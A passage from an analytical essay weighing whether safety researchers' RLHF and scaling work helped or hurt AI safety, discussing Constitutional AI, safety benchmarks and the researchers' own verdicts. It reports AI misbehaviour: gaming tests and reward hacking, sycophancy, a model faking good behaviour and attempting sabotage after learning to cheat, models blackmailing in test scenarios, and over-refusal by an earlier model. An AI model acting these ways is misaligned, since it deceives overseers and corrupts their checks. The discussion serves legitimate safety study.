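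Critics would also be wrong to read his essay as an admission of fault, because someone can consistently want to reach useful models early and then go slowly. The overhang argument recommends roughly that. But the plan works only if developers can slow down when the time comes, and the race made that harder by giving them more competitors to coordinate with and more money to lose.

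## What safety research gained in return

Premise 5 is that the safety gains from this work did not make up for the added risk. Defenders say the work fixed the basic misbehaviour of language models, helped researchers develop better alignment methods and let them study failures in real systems. They also say it taught safety researchers engineering and made AI progress easier to forecast. A gain counts against the premise only if it reduces the catastrophic risks that the researchers feared and would otherwise have come too late.

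### Fixing basic misbehaviour

RLHF made GPT-3 follow instructions far more reliably and make things up less often. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. He thinks few people will listen to a warning that RLHF will eventually fail if nobody has tried it and models still misbehave in much simpler ways. He adds that a lot of older alignment research was necessary only if learning from human judgement took impractical amounts of data. The 2017 experiments suggested that it didn't, so researchers could turn to the ways RLHF might actually fail.

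That avoided some wasted effort, but fixing ordinary misbehaviour is a weak answer to premise 5. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is mostly a nuisance, and companies did not need safety researchers to tell them to fix it.

A participant in a 2022 forum discussion said that safety researchers had also done the early work to move AI laboratories away from fully automatic rewards, such as winning a game or proving a theorem, because a system trained only on those might become very capable before it learned to follow instructions. Laboratories adopted human feedback, but they have since gone back to automatic rewards for mathematics and programming, so this gain was partly temporary.

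### Methods built on a learned reward

Christiano considers debate and recursive reward modelling plausible ways to align AI systems somewhat more capable than people. Both build directly on RLHF.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling on the assumption that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the method, the first system learns its reward from human feedback alone, and each later system learns from feedback that the one before it helped to produce. For example, a person judging a computer program too long to read could use one assistant to look for security flaws and another to explain what each part does. The first round is ordinary RLHF, so a fault in it could affect every later system. Leike and colleagues stressed that the plan might not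 work.

Constitutional AI went further in practice, because Anthropic used it to train Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann were all among them. They trained the model in six steps:

1. They gave a helpful RLHF model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
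2. They asked the model to criticise its own answer according to one of 16 written principles, and then to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each prompt, choosing the principle at random.
3. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers from the RLHF model.
4. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model judged which of them better fitted a principle.
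5. They trained a reward model on these judgements and on people's judgements of helpfulness.
6. They used reinforcement learning to make the model from step 3 score well on that reward.

The judge in step 4 gives a probability, p, that answer A is the better one, and the reward model learns from that number. The standard loss for this is:

loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Here d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in RLHF. When p = 1, the formula is the RLHF loss. Otherwise the loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, or d = ln[p / (1 − p)]. If the judge gives A a probability of 80 per cent, training moves the difference in scores towards 1.39. If it gives A a probability of 100 per cent, training keeps pushing the scores further apart.

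Bai and colleagues found that all-or-nothing labels gave much worse results than probabilities. When the judge reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent for nearly every choice. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which keeps the target difference in scores below about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

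The method keeps most of RLHF and replaces one source of judgements:

| Part of the training | RLHF | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of helpfulness | People | People |
| Judgements of harmfulness | People | A language model applying written principles |
| Reward model | Learns from the comparisons | The same |
| Reinforcement learning | Maximises the learned reward | The same |

People still supplied 135,296 of the 318,127 comparisons, or about 43 per cent. The rewriting stage needs only a model that can follow instructions, which supervised training could have produced. The remaining steps need the reward model and the reinforcement learning that Christiano's and Irving's teams had adapted to language models.

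Anthropic's earlier RLHF model often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because the people comparing its answers rewarded evasion. In tests with 52-billion-parameter models, crowdworkers found the constitutional model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it was rarely evasive. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, while the older model had learned from people who were not given that instruction.

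Constitutional AI is good evidence that RLHF led to new methods, but it is less clear whether RLHF led to protection against catastrophe. Bai and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems that perform at or above human level, but they tested the method on answers that crowdworkers could judge. The method also has obvious commercial advantages, since it needs fewer human labels and produces a chatbot that refuses less often.

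### How much could have waited

In the comments on his post, Christiano says the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suited small models. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Outsiders estimate that Curie has roughly 7 billion parameters, so the methods apparently needed a model several times larger than the full GPT-3.

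This removes much of the value of having RLHF early. If the next step was impossible until about 2022, having the method in 2019 gave safety research little more than having it two or three years later would have. Some benefit remains, because without the work of the whole safety circle the full method might not have been ready even then. Constitutional AI is also a partial exception, because it worked with a 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues found that larger language models were better at recognising harmful answers, and expected models larger than theirs to match reward models trained on human judgements.

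The mistake also partly supports the safety argument for scaling, because debate turned out to need much bigger models than anyone had in 2019. But safety researchers did not have to build those models themselves, because other companies were already enlarging theirs.

### Studying failures in real systems

Christiano expected RLHF to fail in instructive ways, and it did. In Constitutional AI, for example, when Bai and colleagues trained too long against their reward model, the chatbot became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. It had learned to produce responses that the reward model overrated, which researchers call reward hacking.

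By 2023, researchers had enough experience with RLHF to write a long survey of its problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separated faults that better practice could fix from those that would require a different method. A company can choose and train its labellers more carefully, for example, but it cannot get reliable judgements from people about work that is beyond them. A model that learns from approval also has an incentive to mislead the people who give it.

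Casper and colleagues cite experiments that show both difficulties. People with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. A robotic hand trained to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because this looked like grasping to the people judging it. They also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. RLHF had not eliminated it and sometimes made it worse, but models also showed it before RLHF, so the cause was uncertain.

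These problems have continued in much stronger models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Anthropic reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests instead of solving the problem. Such cheating comes mainly from automatic rewards, so it is a limitation of reinforcement learning in general more than of human feedback.

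*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge tended to behave worse, with a rank correlation of −0.44. This was an exploratory study using artificial scenarios, but OpenAI's agents also carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. It isn't clear which part of their training failed, but human feedback was not enough to prevent the attack.

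These failures are evidence both for and against premise 5. Researchers can now study reward hacking and deception directly, as Christiano hoped. But most of the useful examples come from models far stronger than any OpenAI had in 2020, and companies would have built those models and found the failures even without an early start on RLHF.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics think RLHF has made the deeper problems harder to deal with. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to the people judging it, so harmful behaviour that looks good to them will pass. A company that sees only good behaviour may then stop looking for problems.

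Christiano makes three points in reply. Researchers can still study the problems by training models without RLHF, or with a weak judge whose mistakes a stronger judge can catch. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its judge, which is the failure he most wants to understand. And a company that found a problem RLHF could hide would use RLHF then, or some cruder fix. He thinks the objection depends on "an unreasonably optimistic model" of how superficial problems lead people to deep solutions.

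In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment that offers some evidence for each side. They taught a model about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training process that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour. After the researchers applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

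This is very close to what the critics had predicted, since a company that tested only the chatbot would have thought the problem was solved. But the researchers found the problem because they had built a realistic example and looked for it, and more varied RLHF training was one of the remedies that worked. Christiano's reply is convincing for a laboratory that checks beyond the situations it trained on, but less convincing for a company in a hurry.

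Other critics think that no method based on human judgement can align a system much more capable than people. Christiano accepts that if they are right, most of the benefits he claims are not real. He doubts they are right because nearly all their arguments apply only to AI above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He also thinks it is unclear whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He says the existing arguments might justify a 50 per cent probability of such deception, but not 90 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 90 per cent should give the RLHF work very little credit under premise 5.

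### Engineering and forecasting

RLHF also gave safety researchers practice in making ideas work on large models, which Christiano thinks would help even if the eventual solution looked nothing like RLHF. He says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice, though some are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants. In Christiano's experience, complicated systems become manageable if people build them in small steps. If safety researchers refused any work useful to companies, the field might reach the critical period with nobody who could implement its ideas.

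Anthropic's safety research is some evidence that this happened, because people who had trained GPT-3 and developed RLHF could go on to run experiments like those above. Anthropic also used the same skills to build Claude, a commercial competitor to ChatGPT. Engineering experience helps a laboratory with any project, so its value for safety depends on which projects the laboratory chooses.

The scaling laws also helped people outside the laboratories. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities each time the effective compute used for its models grew fourfold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3's. Such rules make sense only if compute is a fair guide to what a model can do.

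Compute thresholds are also crude, because a smooth curve for a model's loss does not show when a particular dangerous skill will appear, as Ganguli and colleagues found with arithmetic. Companies have to test each model to learn whether it has such a skill. Other researchers were close to the same formulas, so regulators would probably have had similar thresholds by 2023 without OpenAI's scaling laws paper.

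### Whether safety researchers should avoid useful work

In 2022 a forum user set out a case for leaving RLHF to product teams, without fully endorsing it. The argument was that companies want models that follow instructions, so they will learn to use human feedback anyway. On this view, people worry about AI because they expect that not to be enough. Safety researchers are few, so they should work on the problems RLHF will leave unsolved, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want.

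Someone replied that this was a good rule of thumb, but that safety researchers might try things a product team would not, such as making a reward model's error rate extremely low. Another participant thought safety researchers had been right to develop human feedback, because debate and similar methods needed it, but that they should by then have stopped refining it. That advice is hard to fault for 2022, but it is less helpful for 2017, when OpenAI had no product teams working on language models that could have taken over the work.

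Christiano objects to the broader idea that researchers should slow AI down by declining to make it do what people want. He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. This might keep taxes down, but the taxes people did pay would do more harm than necessary. Similarly, avoiding RLHF might delay AI slightly but leave existing AI worse behaved.

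The comparison is fair if, as he believes, RLHF adds little to the dangerous kind of capability. A critic would say that ChatGPT started a race to build more powerful AI, while improving a tax code doesn't start a race to raise taxes.

Leike and colleagues had a more direct reason for wanting alignment to be useful. They worried about an alignment tax, as the InstructGPT researchers later did, and in 2018 they required that an aligned system cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one.

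Christiano debated the question with another researcher after ChatGPT's release. The other researcher wanted safety work to aim explicitly for the smallest possible effect on general capabilities. Christiano proposed to weigh the two effects:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. If one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, and another yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, their values are 10 − X and 1, so the first is better if X is less than 9. Choosing projects only by their ratio of safety to capabilities would favour the second whatever the value of X. Christiano also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their work's side effects on capabilities, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent.

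The other researcher did not trust people to make this calculation, because companies compete, useful work pays well, and researchers are good at finding reasons to do it. In this view, a strict rule protects researchers from their own reasoning. The same researcher also distinguished general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning, from commercial value, and thought that research on honesty or on resistance to attack could improve a product without making the model more intelligent. Christiano answered that poor reliability was holding back many applications, so any real improvement in reliability would also bring in money.

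He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against scaling up models faster to study their safety sooner. Such scaling aims directly at capabilities, and safety researchers could do most of the same studies later, once larger models existed anyway. His defence of RLHF therefore does not extend to GPT-3. A strict rule against useful research would have ruled out both, and probably Constitutional AI as well.

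### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A rule against capabilities externalities requires a way to distinguish safety progress from capabilities progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by measurement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capabilities improvements as safety improvements.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put every test on the same scale. They then calculated a weighted sum of each model's scores:

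capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised score on one test. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation:

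ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent. A high ρ suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capabilities, and a negative ρ means that more capable models tend to do worse on it.

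| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight of work that people cannot easily check | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37% |
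| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. These included preference tests such as MT-Bench, which supports the critics, since RLHF trains a model to produce what people prefer. The sycophancy result is more favourable to RLHF, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −66 per cent, in base models without chat training. RLHF is therefore probably not the main reason that larger models flatter people more.

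The method compares different models, so it cannot show what a training method does to one model, and this matters for premise 5. TruthfulQA scores correlate with capabilities across models, yet InstructGPT gave far more true and informative answers than GPT-3 after the same pre-training. Ren and colleagues accept that some measures are sound when researchers hold the model fixed, but object that researchers often forget to do this.

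Newer tests show a similar pattern, with exceptions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capabilities than to one another, and more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. But in tests of refusal, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which general ability does not explain. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

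Wang and colleagues examined benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Its main score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The score is also easy to game. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2π / (1 + π). With 52.7 per cent unsafe, that is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

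A poor benchmark can mislead the public as well as researchers. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, is more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. A company can therefore appear to have made its model fairer when it has only made it better at reasoning.

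## What the researchers later said about their own work

Christiano has publicly judged his own work and OpenAI's several times, usually with reasons and sometimes with numbers. Hilton gave his opinion of OpenAI while he worked there. Amodei has mostly defended the strategy of building powerful models to learn how to make them safe. These judgements are easy to misquote because they concern different things. Christiano, for example, stands by RLHF but also thinks OpenAI sped up AI, with significant downsides.

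| Date | Who | What he was judging | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Christiano | Faster AI progress | Highly uncertain whether it helps or harms |
| 2022 | Hilton | OpenAI's capabilities work | Would rather slow it down, but very unsure |
| August 2022 | Christiano | OpenAI's effect on timelines | A significant cost that OpenAI did not adequately consider |
| January 2023 | Christiano | His own RLHF research | Stands by it |
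| 2023 | Amodei | Building the most powerful models | Good on balance, with a lot on both sides |
| October 2023 | Christiano | The publicity around ChatGPT | Probably harmful, but not clearly |
| October 2023 | Christiano | Alignment research, including any speed-up it causes | Worth doing |

### Christiano before OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California* (2015), published seven months before OpenAI began, summarizes a conversation with Christiano. He thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. He also saw possible benefits, such as using AI to reduce other threats to humanity's survival, and was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

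He was less uncertain about the effect of a funder worried about AI safety paying for AI research, including research that might bring very advanced AI sooner. He thought this would probably reduce the risk, because the funder might push the field towards safety. He also favoured general improvements to the field, such as bringing in talented researchers, because these improvements would also help safety projects.

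Christiano therefore already had this kind of defence before ChatGPT. He knew about the possible downsides before he started and thought that safety-minded people could do more good by joining the field than by staying out. But he was talking about a funder, and the claim that safety researchers should themselves help build larger language models goes further.

### His judgement of OpenAI in 2022

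In August 2022, about a year and a half after he left OpenAI, Christiano wrote in a forum comment that the company had meaningfully sped up AI. He added that plenty of safety-focused employees had objected to decisions that sped things up, and that this was ultimately related to many departures, though not directly to his own.

He also thought it was fairly clear by then that a company focused on making the long-term future good should not be publishing or releasing better systems. He wrote that it probably should not even be developing them, so the main question was how bad OpenAI's conduct was. This was three months before ChatGPT came out, so he was not reacting to its success.

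Christiano's account describes the safety-focused employees as cautious, which is only partly right. According to Hao, they objected to the release of GPT-3, but Amodei had pushed to scale as fast as possible. Christiano's criticism of OpenAI's decisions therefore applies to some of the safety group as well.

### RLHF and the later footnote

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano wrote that he still stood behind his basic reasons for the work, but that each project described as RLHF research needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. His examples of such work included preventing rare but disastrous errors, getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge them, and finding cases where a model has information that it does not give its users. Research that only made a chatbot more pleasant would not meet this standard.

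In the comments, he said that "the big argument for negative impact" came from safety-motivated people being involved in training language models, not from RLHF. He stopped short of admitting that the impact was negative, adding that he disagreed with the forum community's evaluations of almost everything and that this was just a more interesting disagreement. But the argument also applies to him, since his team built tools for training large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

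He was harsher about ChatGPT. He said it was reasonable to think that releasing it had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

In a later footnote, which is undated but mentions Nielsen's 2023 essay, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He was counting both RLHF and his part in early language model training. He wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, but he did not think that causing a ChatGPT-like awakening a week sooner was a major harm. He reasoned that few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week of their work mattered little, and an earlier awakening might even have helped.

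He thus accepts some responsibility for the speed-up but not for serious harm. The ranking also qualifies his argument in the original post that people should expect safety research to contribute little to capabilities, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed things up. He allowed for exceptions, and by his own estimate he was probably one.

### The October 2023 interview

Christiano discussed the charge at length with Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Patel advertised the episode by asking whether Christiano regretted inventing RLHF. In the interview, Patel was less blunt, saying that ChatGPT must have brought billions of dollars into AI and that Christiano presumably thought this was worth it. Christiano replied by judging several effects separately.

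He said that slower AI development would be quite good on balance. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done harm by speeding up development. He thought this harm was much less than a general acceleration of AI would do, because the publicity had also made the world start preparing. He was glad that governments were discussing AI in 2023 rather than a year later.

Earlier in 2023 he had thought that faster progress was by then probably harmful, though he allowed that he might change his mind. In October he still thought it harmful. He told Patel that if developers slowed down for a year, they would later make up half to two-thirds of that time, because they would pick up the easy improvements faster. That would leave a net delay of four to six months, which he thought was worth having. But he thought a pause would do more harm than good if chipmakers kept expanding production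 during it.

He still considered alignment research worthwhile because he expected it to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year. But he conceded that getting AI systems to do what people want is part of what makes the technology work, so alignment research contributes to all the other harms that AI can cause. For example, a dictator has always needed many people to carry out his orders, and reliable AI could replace them.

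Christiano said that people would not build AI systems at all if alignment were bad enough, so poor alignment gives society some protection against misuse. But he thought few other forms of protection would sacrifice as much, and he would first limit computing power or the most powerful models. He accepted that someone who thinks AI is harmful on balance, even without the risk of takeover, could easily conclude that alignment research does more harm than good. This is close to Nielsen's position, though the two differ mainly in how much weight they give to takeover.

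Patel asked how the calculation could work if slowing AI was meant to gain time for alignment research, but that research itself sped up AI. Christiano answered that if lost time for alignment were the only harm from faster progress, alignment research could never do more harm than good. He said it can do more harm than good only because faster progress also leaves less time for other things to improve, such as laws, institutions and public understanding.

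Christiano's answer goes too far. Suppose one researcher's early work brings powerful AI forward by three days, and 1,000 people would have spent those days on alignment. The field loses 3,000 days of work, or about eight years of one person's time, which may be more than the early work was worth. His answer is more convincing if the lost days come from a period when hardly anyone worked on alignment, as his remark about 2018 assumes.

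Near the end of the interview, Patel asked how to recognise theoretical ideas that will matter in practice. Christiano said it was exciting to have worked on something with a real effect, but that RLHF was simple and he had more or less expected somebody to do it, so "it was mostly a case of acceleration". In context, he meant that he had made RLHF happen sooner, and he was not estimating his effect on AI as a whole. By contrast, he thought the mathematical project he was then working on might never happen unless his group did it. He did not present this change in the kind of work he chose as correcting a mistake.

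### Hilton's view from inside OpenAI

Hilton published his opinions in 2022, while working at OpenAI. He guessed that, other things being equal, he would rather the company slow down its capabilities work than speed it up, but he was very unsure. He thought OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment, because an extra unit of alignment research did society significantly more good than an extra unit of capabilities research.

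Hilton also thought that GPT-3 and the API had drawn much more attention to large language models and created a somewhat competitive spirit around them, which he saw as having both advantages and disadvantages. He believed OpenAI had not predicted this, although doing so would have been "challenging, but not impossible". His account supports the critics on one point, because it comes from an employee and dates from before ChatGPT. However, it is milder than Christiano's judgement and concerns the company rather than Hilton's own alignment research.

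### Amodei's defence

In 2023 Amodei explained to Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, why he thought safety research needed the largest models. He compared scaling and safety to two snakes coiled around each other. One of his examples was debate, which he and his colleagues had written about at OpenAI in 2018. He thought that even in 2023 it needed models at or beyond the frontier. He said that safety methods are easy to think of, but that researchers discover how they fail only by trying them.

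He called the trade-offs of working at the frontier "net positive" but said there was a lot on both sides. He said Anthropic should stop trying to keep up if doing so became too expensive, and that the company would support a decision by governments to scale more slowly. His argument explains why a safety researcher would want access to the largest available model, but it does less to explain why safety researchers should have built the first model of GPT-3's size, since they could have studied a rival's model later.

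Amodei later cited Anthropic's restraint as evidence of its intentions. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences.

Giving up a possible lead is better evidence of good faith than a statement of principles. But it also shows that Amodei thought one company's decision might start a race, which fits poorly with the claim that the race was bound to happen anyway. He may have expected only to postpone it. In 2020, he and his colleagues had been less careful with GPT-3, publishing its size and training settings.

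In mid-2025 Amodei told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. His father died in 2006 of an illness that then killed about 50 per cent of patients, and within four years a new treatment could cure 95 per cent. Amodei therefore thinks more people die when science moves slowly, and he would not regard a speed-up as harmful in itself. A little over a year later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for a slowdown, but he based this on what AI had become by then.

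He came closest to criticising his own past when he discussed OpenAI's leaders. He told Big Technology that people who work for a dishonest leader are "just contributing to something bad", however much they advance the technology. Taken literally, this would apply to some of his own work on GPT-3. But he was explaining why he left, and he blamed the people he worked for.

Clark told Big Technology that the strangest thing about Anthropic's early days was how inevitable so much of it felt from the inside. The founders had done the scaling laws research and could see how models would get good. This only weakly supports the claim that others would soon have done the same, because the founders' certainty came partly from their own discoveries and their rivals had seen less of the evidence.

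### Explanations and silence

The researchers have sometimes discussed their work without defending or regretting it. In the 2024 video, Anthropic's co-founders explain why they did the scaling work, but even good reasons would not show that it turned out well. Schulman has discussed how OpenAI built ChatGPT and why people liked it. Leike and Lowe commented on a draft of Hilton's post, but they did not necessarily share its opinions.

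A researcher's silence about their past work is not a reliable sign of what they think of it. People keep quiet because they are busy, feel loyal to former colleagues, or have nothing to add. Some also had legal and financial reasons, since until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

### How far to trust these accounts

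The researchers know more than outsiders about what they were trying to do between 2017 and 2020, and about who else was willing to do it. Schulman and Hilton were still at OpenAI when ChatGPT was released, but Christiano and Amodei had left almost two years earlier, so Christiano was reasoning as an outsider when he discussed who built it and how.

Nobody has inside knowledge of what would have happened if these researchers had not done the work. A researcher who knows that his colleagues were ready to continue without him can say with some authority that he would have been replaced, but he is usually guessing, like everyone else, about what Google would have done.

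Amodei has by far the largest known stake in whether safety-minded people should have raced to the frontier, since answering no would undermine the case for his own company. Big Technology gave Anthropic's valuation as $61 billion in mid-2025, and Fortune (2025) gives a later figure of $380 billion. TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, notes that his argument for building powerful models may be true but is "also good for business". TIME had its own connection to Anthropic, since the magazine's owner runs Salesforce, an investor in the company.

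Christiano had weaker ties to the industry. When Patel interviewed him, he ran the Alignment Research Center, which worked with the large laboratories on recognising when a model would be too dangerous to scale further. He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board. Like anyone, he would prefer not to have helped cause a disaster, and that could bias his view of his own work. In 2022 he blamed motivated reasoning for some of the arguments popular at OpenAI, and there is no reason to think he is immune to it.

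Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Christiano gained nothing by ranking himself among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI. Hilton wrote in a post that he would rather slow OpenAI's capabilities work. Altman and Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, had read the post in draft. Their review might have softened it, which makes its criticisms more credible and its praise less so.

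Amodei told Patel that he had formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at Baidu. He also said that in 2020 he had wondered whether more reinforcement learning would be a better use of effort than further scaling, and that he was surprised by how much larger models kept improving. He said he had been right about some things and wrong about most. These admissions make his account more believable and give reason to distrust any version in which the founders foresaw the whole path.

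In an online debate in December 2022, Christiano made several predictions that hindsight could not have shaped. He expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 per cent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks looked significant but rather subtle, he expected companies to delay development by three to six months out of concern. These forecasts matter to his defence because it relies on companies taking safety more seriously as the danger gets closer. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in 2026 is well short of three months, but it is an early case and involves one company.

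An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 said in a reply to Ellen's essay that they had written down what would be grounds for quitting. They wrote part of the list before joining and added to it when new topics came up, such as the company's safety policy. One addition was a severe or wilful violation of that policy. They had also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Such a list is a sensible guard against gradually excusing an employer, but the employee would not publish it in full, so outsiders cannot use it as a check. A critic also asked what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy when it became too burdensome.

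Habryka and Christiano disagreed about what Christiano had expected from RLHF, and they had no such record to settle it. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, Christiano had thought it quite unlikely that RLHF would have as large an effect as it did. He added that he might be misremembering the details, and that some of the conversation was online and could be looked up.

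Christiano replied that his position had not changed, but his points were about timing and don't settle how large an effect he had expected. If Habryka remembers correctly, Christiano misjudged the commercial importance of his own work, or at least of the product it went into, and his later estimates of its effect deserve less trust. The closest thing to a written record, a 2019 paper by Ziegler, Christiano and colleagues, shows that the team foresaw the use of RLHF for dialogue, but it doesn't show how big they thought the market would be.
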